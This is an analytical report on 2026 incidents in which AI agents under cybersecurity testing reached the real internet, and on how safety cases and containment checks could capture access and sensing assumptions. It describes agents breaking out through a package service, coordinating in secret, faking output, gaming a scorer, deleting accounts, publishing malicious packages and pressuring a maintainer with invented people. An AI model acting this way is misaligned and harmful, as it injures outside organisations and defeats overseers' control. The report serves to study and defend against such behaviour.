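There had been warnings. According to OpenAI, agents in training had got online through the same service by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were online again through a different flaw. OpenAI didn't connect the agents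 to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Each repair dealt with a particular flaw, but the agents could still use a shared service with internet access. The events of May were already good evidence against the access assumption itself.

OpenAI had also assumed that the agents couldn't reach one another. In six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly by leaving them in the package service (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. A safety argument that considers one agent at a time could easily miss this.

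These agents knew Hugging Face was real. Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. They had already worked out how to generate flags that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI first reported that they did it to get the answers.

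Expecting somebody to check their work led the agents here to look for ways around the check, rather than to behave better as developers might hope. This was partly because many of them had tasks they couldn't do honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The investigators also had trouble observing what the agents did. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Agents had also faked output in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though every case that Wijk and colleagues saw was a small test. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That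 is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI meant different attempts or different logs.

### The internet that Anthropic thought was closed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January. All four happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, which told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

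Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, so none of them had to break through a barrier to get online. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems were off limits.

In the July report, Anthropic explained that it ran these tests without the usual safeguards to find out what the underlying model could do. It added that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", which explicitly makes safety depend on limiting the model's access. The incidents show that this condition was not met, but they give no reason to doubt the claim itself. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing could have revealed the problem sooner.

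The models went wrong in different ways:

- **Opus 4.7**, in four runs, failed to get the flag from its intended target. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and broke into its systems. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages.
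- **The research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for a replacement and broke into a real company's system.
- **The early Opus 4.6** accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's system.

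### An internet that was open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The technology writer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a link post that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The attacks were unintended, although AISI had chosen to allow the access that made them possible.

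In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that avoiding it had in several cases depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are weak estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Like the package service at OpenAI, the open internet connected runs that the testers treated as separate.

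AISI made a wrong assumption about how the agents would use their access. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online. AISI said it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

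### What Anthropic's models made of the evidence

AISI couldn't establish when its agents knew they were acting in the real world, and described the evidence so far as a "mixed picture". Anthropic has published much more about its own cases. In July it relied mainly on what the models had written while working. In September, Anthropic (2026) added resampling experiments. In these, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence it sees, and count how often it repeats what it did.

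Mythos 5 noticed early on that PyPI's bot defences looked like those on the real internet. It reasoned that publishing a malicious package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

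Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, while the model in the original run had clearly made that judgment about only around 1%.

Trust in the prompt could explain part of this gap. Suppose the model starts out believing a simulation is 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to one in favour of the real internet. The signs in this run weren't independent, and Anthropic had noted in July that hacking exercises often include realistic details. But over more than 1,800 actions, a model that weighed the evidence fairly should at some point have doubted the prompt, or at least run a proper test, which Mythos 5 never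 did.

Changing what the model said about its surroundings also did little to change its behaviour. Shortly before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, researchers added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went out of bounds about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish.

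A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to keep going.

Opus 4.7 identified its situation more accurately. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed 75% of the time to have authorisation. It had inferred this from the fact that the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model always conceded that it didn't cover them.

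The reruns fit this explanation. Adding a registration record for a long-established business barely changed how often Opus 4.7 interacted with the site, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. More realistic surroundings would not have helped this model, because what it lacked was the information that access was not permitted.

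The research model did test at great length whether its internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

The September reruns make the decision look more like luck. Starting from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

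Instructions that allowed the model to abandon a broken task without penalty had a much larger effect. With them, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to leave but couldn't. Two of the four incidents might not have happened if the models had been able to give up.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed what it kept saying. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said nobody monitoring the test would read them, and in 13% otherwise. Researchers also had a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and its descriptions suggested the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called it simulated. But those descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

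### Trying the situation again

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

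Anthropic warns against reading too much into these rates. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. At AISI, 21% of Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, but that figure comes from a different exercise with a looser count, so it can't show how much these rates overstate bad behaviour in ordinary use.

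The results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but not that newer models are steadily improving. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, did something severely harmful in 22% of the simulated runs, fewer than either of the newer models. In reruns of the research model's transcript, Mythos 5.1 backed off about 75% of the time when it reached the point of attacking neighbouring systems, while Opus 5 almost never did.

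A more basic difficulty is that in every run with a severe action, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, unlike Mythos 5 in the original incident. A simulation can show what a model does when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, but it can't directly show how often the model would reach that conclusion on the real internet. Anthropic still thinks the behaviour matters, since models may not be able to reliably tell simulated environments from real ones.

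### Whether the container failed or the model did

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false belief that was arguably reasonable. In September, it found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said.

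The container's failure explains how a model could reach a real company, and the model's own failure explains why it then attacked. Anthropic still says that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it had used the false prompt to explain both the access and the attack, but it has since changed its explanation of the attack. The experiments make the July explanation hard to accept for Mythos 5, which usually carried on even when it acknowledged that the target might be real. It was never a good explanation for Opus 4.7, which recognized that the company was real.

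Anthropic's July condition, "safe only if contained," doesn't cover how a model should behave outside the container. In September, Anthropic stated a further aim, that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. The incidents are consistent with the July condition, but in them several models fell short of the September aim.

| | Internet closed | Internet open |
|---|---|---|
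| Model keeps to its task | No outside harm | No outside harm, though the mistake may go unnoticed |
| Model goes out of bounds | The attempt fails if the barrier holds | Outsiders may suffer harm |

It is tempting to treat the barrier and the model as independent protections and multiply their failure rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of test environments are open by mistake and that models go out of bounds in 10% of runs. Only 0.1% of runs would then threaten outsiders. But OpenAI's agents made their own opening. If an out-of-bounds model could break through half of the closed environments, the figure would be

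0.10 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times as high. For a model that can attack its container, a failure of the model can cause a failure of the container.

At AISI, the barrier between the agents and the institute's other systems held, and no agent tried to break it. Someone who takes "the container" to mean that barrier can truthfully say it worked, while someone who expected it to protect the public would say there was no container. The AISI case is also partial evidence against blaming the Anthropic incidents entirely on the false prompt. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders at AISI too, where the testers had deliberately granted internet access, but the agents may still have thought the people they targeted were part of the exercise.

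OpenAI could less easily blame a mistake in the setup. It called its agents' behaviour misaligned, but described the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these was rare individually, though the full combination may have been. In its review, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

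All three organisations also had tasks with no permitted solution. At Anthropic, two of the models had lost their targets. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to believe that they could succeed only by going outside the task. The faulty prompts don't fully explain what the agents did, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out exercises that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It had trained one version of the model with some of these exercises and another without them. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. A later experiment compared the released model with a version trained on a wider set of the exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores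 mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. The biased reasoning was a separate problem from Irregular's open network, and fixing one would not have fixed the other.

The findings about Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's own researchers, who relied heavily on AI graders and couldn't check all of the graders' judgments by hand. In September the company announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts and staff, and Anthropic would allow staff to share confidential information. AISI also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. Wijk and colleagues' findings cover only the OpenAI case up to 13 July, so they don't settle what Mythos 5 believed.

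## Writing access and sensing assumptions into a safety case

In each of the three test programmes of summer 2026, the testers relied on a wrong or outdated premise about what the agents could reach or what they would do with it. Engineers in older industries would write such a premise into a safety case, the structured argument for a system's safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to fields such as cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

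### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The author of a safety case starts with a claim, such as "no harmful patch will run on the company's computers", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a list of permissions. Each step also needs an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, or why the evidence supports a claim. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of these steps.

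One of the smaller claims in Ana's case for the patch-writing model was that an engineer reads every patch before any other computer runs it. Suppose her evidence was the company's written review policy. Ben's point about the build server shows that the claim is false. A different defeater would challenge the evidence, since engineers may not follow the policy. Ana could answer Ben by fixing the server, and the other objection with records of actual reviews. If she couldn't answer a defeater, she would have to estimate the remaining risk and find somebody with the authority to accept it. Buhl and colleagues openly left a step blank in their sketch of a safety case based on debate, because they had no answer for it yet.

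Writers of AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises one published case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. This omission matters for access because someone has to argue that the tested system could reach the same things as the deployed system.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

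In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it from outside the company. As they set it out, the argument has two branches that lead to one conclusion:

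1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks that awareness.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

Since the first branch requires both abilities, DeepMind only had to show that the model lacked one of them. It did not have to prove that the model had good aims, which would have been harder.

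For the first branch, DeepMind cited earlier research on situational awareness and drew an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. For the second, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on Gemini. In one stealth test the model had to cover its tracks, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system wouldn't notice. In most of the awareness tests it had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. DeepMind concluded from the results that Gemini fell short on both abilities.

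The phrase "comparable oversight" contains a sensing assumption that people would watch the AI about as well as they watch one another, and an access assumption that the AI would have about as many opportunities to do damage as an employee has.

### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They found it more explicit than most public justifications for deploying an advanced model. But DeepMind hadn't supplied a model of the system, so they couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

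The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean deployment inside DeepMind or throughout Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The same coding assistant, with the same test scores, could serve one research team or everyone who maintains Android, but in the second case a bad change could reach billions of devices.

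The reviewers therefore built their own model of the system, with eleven parts, including the software that assembles the prompt, the memory, the gateway to outside tools, the monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one part, the language model. The reviewers argued that the other parts could supply what the language model lacks. A prompt or a retrieved document might tell it about its situation, and software that chains its actions together might combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful sequence. For example, a model might fail an awareness test because it knows nothing about the company's network, then receive a network diagram with its first real assignment. The reviewers inferred this from their diagram of the system and didn't try it on a running one, but DeepMind's tests couldn't rule it out.

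Nine of the eleven awareness tests also followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

They argued against the first branch by citing two accidents. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In each case, one bad change got through ordinary controls and into a system that could spread it quickly, and nobody needed any skill at hiding.

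Both examples were mistakes, so they don't prove that a saboteur could get the same changes past review on purpose. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm ($1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). But CrowdStrike's was well above it, and one clear case is enough to refute a premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Knight Capital's system sent out about 1,500 orders a second, so anyone who wanted that result would have needed to look innocent only until the code went live, which takes much less stealth than deceiving colleagues for months.

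How much the accidents count against DeepMind also depends on which claim it was making. Most of its paper is about severe harm through scheming, but the headline claim covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The accidents are directly relevant to that assumption.

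DeepMind played a small part in the review. Phuong clarified the intended claim before the project began, and the company could comment on a draft. But Phuong and colleagues had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers list, including that an AI might act too fast for human oversight and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. They still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that Phuong and colleagues neither estimated the risks these defeaters left nor explained why those risks were acceptable. Of the ten defeaters that the reviewers added, five are about what a model's surroundings might supply to it. A company may find these harder to think of because its staff are so used to the surroundings that they don't think to describe them.

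It is unclear whether DeepMind ever used the case to decide on a deployment. The reviewers held it to the standard for such a decision, and a research exercise wouldn't need all the documents they found missing. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, so a reader could easily think it was more than an exercise.

### A low risk, and the premise that keeps it low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes a similar argument in more parts, dividing its case about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected all its behaviour.

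Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

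METR and Anthropic therefore agree that the risk was low but rely on different premises. If the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, a more capable model removes much of the reason to believe the risk is low, even if every safeguard stays in place, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. Barrett and colleagues made the same complaint about DeepMind's case, which covered a model's immediate successors for four months. Situational awareness makes an assistant more useful, so the developer would spend those months trying to create an ability that, according to the case, was missing.

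In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of a different part of the same report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

A reviewer's conclusions also depend on what the reviewer can observe. Barrett and colleagues had only public documents about DeepMind's system. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Public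 reports can still include unfavorable facts about access. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the August report's disclosures.

### Ways of writing access down

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted a description of the system and its environment, and several fields have vocabularies for writing such a description. To compare these vocabularies, suppose a coding agent can install software packages from a server inside its company, as OpenAI's agents could.

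Stix and colleagues would call the package service an affordance, and they would call a rule that limits the agent to installing approved packages a permission. They also include the deployment context, which combines the intended use with the environment. They advise a company to ask whether the task needs the affordance, then to work through every action it could make possible and restrict it with permissions. Someone who did this for OpenAI's service would have had to consider an attack on the service itself. Stix and colleagues also follow Sharkey and colleagues (2024) in counting retrieval databases and certain kinds of prompts as part of the AI system. By that definition, a company that connects its agent to a new collection of documents has changed the system, even though the model is the same.

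The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists "affordances" among the sources of systemic risk, including access to tools, computing power and physical systems. This works well as a checklist because it prompts a developer to consider a laboratory robot as well as a web browser, but it is too general to show what one agent can reach on a given day.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use "system-in-context" for a system together with the environment it operates in. For the package service, the system-in-context would include the server's own internet connection and the staff who maintain it. In their example, RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, wants a coding agent to write code for its products. They consider the risk that the agent might be scheming.

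RobotCorp could start from DeepMind's published case, but in RobotCorp's setting a bad change could end up in a machine standing next to a factory worker. While working through the example, Barrett and colleagues withdrew an inherited premise about oversight and raised three timing problems with the claim that RobotCorp could take the agent down. Staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the claim was still in force, and robots already sold might contain some of its code, which switching off the agent wouldn't remove. They add that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but that developers don't currently provide one.

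Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads in daylight and dry weather, below a certain speed. When the car leaves those conditions, it has to hand over to a person or come to a safe stop. The idea transfers well to AI agents because it pairs each limit with a response for when that limit no longer holds. It also relies on a sensing assumption, that the car can tell when it has left the domain. A car can easily detect rain, but nobody may notice when a colleague changes a firewall rule that restricts an AI agent.

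*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the most exact statement. In its design, an agent must attach a mathematical proof to every action it requests, showing that the action keeps within an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The paper proves that the contract holds for any agent, even a malicious one.

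That guarantee needs an isolation assumption, which is that the agent affects the world only through requests that the Airlock carries out. Take a travel budget of €2,000. The Airlock keeps a ledger and reserves money before each payment, which gives

money charged ≤ money reserved ≤ €2,000.

Suppose the ledger shows €900 reserved, so the Airlock will accept a booking of up to €1,100. If the agent also has a card number that the Airlock has no record of, and spends €500 with it, the total can reach €2,500 even though every proof was correct and the ledger never went above €2,000. The extra payment violates the first inequality, and no proof about the ledger can rule this out.

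Isolation isn't strictly necessary, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out. An agent can keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the contract. Otherwise, the proofs have to assume isolation. If every proof had to allow for anything the agent might do outside the Airlock, including overspending at any moment, no proof could succeed and the Airlock would refuse every request.

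They also propose four ways to deal with an assumption. The parties can prove it from other premises, make somebody responsible for keeping it true, reduce the chance or the consequences of its failing, or accept the risk. They record these choices in a tree, so that if a payment provider changes its access rules, they can see which contracts to review.

### A register for an imagined coding agent

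A company can combine these ideas in a register of assumptions. The example below is an illustration, with an invented company and invented results. The company's agent fixes bugs inside a sealed test machine, using a model that runs on an outside provider's servers. Its safety case makes five claims:

1. Nothing the agent writes runs outside the test machine until an engineer approves it.
2. The agent can't reach any computer outside the company except the model provider's.
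3. The company would notice an attempt to break these limits and could stop every copy of the agent within an hour.
4. Engineers would catch most harmful patches.
5. The agent rarely tries to break its limits.

The first six rows of the register are about access and the last four are about sensing.

| Channel | Limit | Who can change it | Evidence | Expires | Claims that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
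| Network | The test machine connects only to the model provider and the package server | Network team | Staff tried other connections on 1 December and all failed | 31 December, or any firewall change | 2 |
| Package server | It holds approved packages and has no internet connection | Platform team | Staff inspected its connections on 1 December | 31 December, or any change to the server | 2 |
| Build server | It runs only the exact version that an engineer approved | Build team | It refused an unapproved trial patch | 31 December, or any change to the build rules | 1 |
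| Passwords and keys | The test machine holds none that work elsewhere | Any engineer who starts a session | A scan at the start of each session | End of the session | 1, 2, 3 |
| Copies | Only the platform team can start one | Platform team | The team's count matches the provider's bill | After one week | 3 |
| People | Staff don't widen the agent's access because it asks | Every manager | A review of access changes since October | 31 January | 1, 2, 3 |
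| Patch review | Engineers catch at least 80% of harmful patches | Managers, who set the workload | Engineers caught 46 of 50 planted patches in November | 28 February, or more than 20 patches a day per engineer | 4 |
| Command log | It records every command, on a machine the agent can't reach | Security team | The log matched a list of 200 known commands | 31 December | 3 |
| Instructions | They correctly state which systems are real and which are off limits | Whoever writes the task | A second engineer checks them | End of the task | 5 |
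| Test recognition | The agent can't tell test tasks from real ones | The model's developer, with each new version | None | Not in force | 5 |

Exact wording matters most in the package server row. OpenAI's test showed that limiting the agent's own connection isn't enough, so the register specifies limits on the server's connection. The company could instead have written that the agent can't break into the server, but after July 2026 it would need very good evidence for that.

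The third column shows how easily a limit could change. Only the network team can open the firewall, but any engineer in a hurry can leave a password on the test machine, and that would undermine three of the five claims. The expiry column addresses limits that go out of date without anyone changing them. An expiry date would at least have forced somebody at AISI to renew the decision to allow open internet access.

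Engineers caught 92% of the 50 planted patches, but the register lists a catch rate of only 80%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as about 81%, and real harmful patches may be harder to spot than planted ones. The row also expires if engineers have to read too many patches, because tired reviewers catch less.

The company has no evidence for the last row, so it can't use the agent's good behaviour in tests to support the fifth claim. It can either drop that claim or have someone with authority accept the risk. The other four claims still hold because none of them depends on the agent's good intentions.

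Filling in the table also exposes a channel that the second claim treats as harmless. Every time the agent calls the model, it sends the provider whatever it is reading. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an outside service receives this information even if a proof guards every action. If the company's code is secret, the company needs either to add a row about what the provider may keep or to use a model that runs on its own machines.

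An honest register can make a system look worse. The second claim depends on four rows, for the network, the package server, passwords and people. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all four are true is then

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

If the company left out passwords and people, the same calculation would give 90%, although nothing about the agent had changed. A manager who compares two safety cases by their totals would favor the one with fewer rows. It makes more sense to ask which row is weakest and what it would take to strengthen it.

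### The objection that no list is complete

The obvious objection to a register is that it may omit the channel that causes the disaster, like the flaw in OpenAI's package service. Anthropic had trouble listing even its own past test runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. That search missed another set in which the model also had access, which included the fourth incident.

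Part of the answer is to list what the company allows and forbid everything else. The isolation assumption in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does this by ruling out any effect outside the approved requests, through any channel. It mentions files, network connections and shared memory only as examples. In the register, the network row permits two connections and excludes all others. If the agent finds a third, the row is false and the second claim fails, even if nobody had thought of that connection.

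This doesn't remove the difficulty, because the company now has to show that there is no third connection, and it can try only the routes it can think of. It is still an improvement, because people can look for signs of a forbidden connection without knowing how the agent might make one. In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had its model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

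Incomplete lists also catch ordinary mistakes, and several of the failures so far have been ordinary. Two of them could be found without imagining a new kind of attack. Ben found the build server by knowing how the company tests its code. The internet connection in Anthropic's tests was open because two companies had misunderstood each other, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route beforehand could have revealed it.

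People may also fill in a register and then forget it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls the result "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made. It also discusses the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team could abuse a register by copying last month's rows and changing the dates. This is harder if each row needs a fresh result and names somebody who will have to explain a failure, but a determined manager could still get round that.

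A register can't support a claim about a system that finds routes its overseers couldn't recognise even while it was using them. Carlsmith's doubts about confining a superintelligence apply fully here. For weaker systems, the company can at least ask what would happen if the agent had an unlisted channel. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest something close to this when they ask decision-makers to record what they don't understand about a system and whether it matters. For the imagined coding agent, an unlisted channel would matter a great deal if the test machine held customers' records, and much less if it held only code the company had already published. Moving the records elsewhere would reduce the harm from every unlisted channel out of that machine, without anyone having to identify the channels first.

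## Testing whether the assumptions hold

The imagined company in the last section had a recent test result for nearly every row of its register, but some kinds of test give much better evidence than others. By July 2026 Anthropic had records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and still didn't know that some of its test machines were connected to the internet. Trying to load a web page from one of those machines would have shown this in a minute.

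### Following every route out

A tester starts on paper, listing everything the agent's machine is allowed to contact, then everything each of those can contact, and continuing until every route either ends or reaches the outside world. In OpenAI's test, the route had two steps, from the agent to the package service and from there to the internet. A tester who checked only the agent's own connections would have marked the agent as offline.

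According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox before the agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get past it. It is safer to assume that the agent controls any service it can send requests to, and then see what it could reach from there, than to rely on what each service is meant to do. OpenAI now designs its research systems in roughly this way, allowing for the possibility that an individual workload, service or machine has been compromised.

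Credentials also need tracing. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for the package service, and the agents used them to leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw.

### Trying the doors from inside

A diagram shows how people believe the network is set up, so someone has to test the routes it marks as closed from the agent's own machine. A short script can try to reach a public website, another agent's machine and a computer elsewhere in the company. A failed attempt might only mean that the script is broken, so the testers should also check that it works on a machine they know is online.

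According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, and the model is told to stop and report if it gets out. Ideally this happens offline, inside a second sandbox.

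The two checks find different faults. An escape attempt tests how well the containment holds, but because it takes place offline, it might not reveal that somebody has left the real environment connected. The connection script would reveal that but wouldn't find an unknown flaw in a package service. The escape attempt also relies on a sensing assumption, that the model tries as hard when people ask it to escape as it would when stuck on a task.

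### Why a thousand clean runs prove little

Suppose a company skips these checks and relies on experience. It has run 1,000 tests, and no agent has attacked an outsider. If each run has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed in July, would contain about 420 failures.

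Anthropic found that an AI had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. They would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

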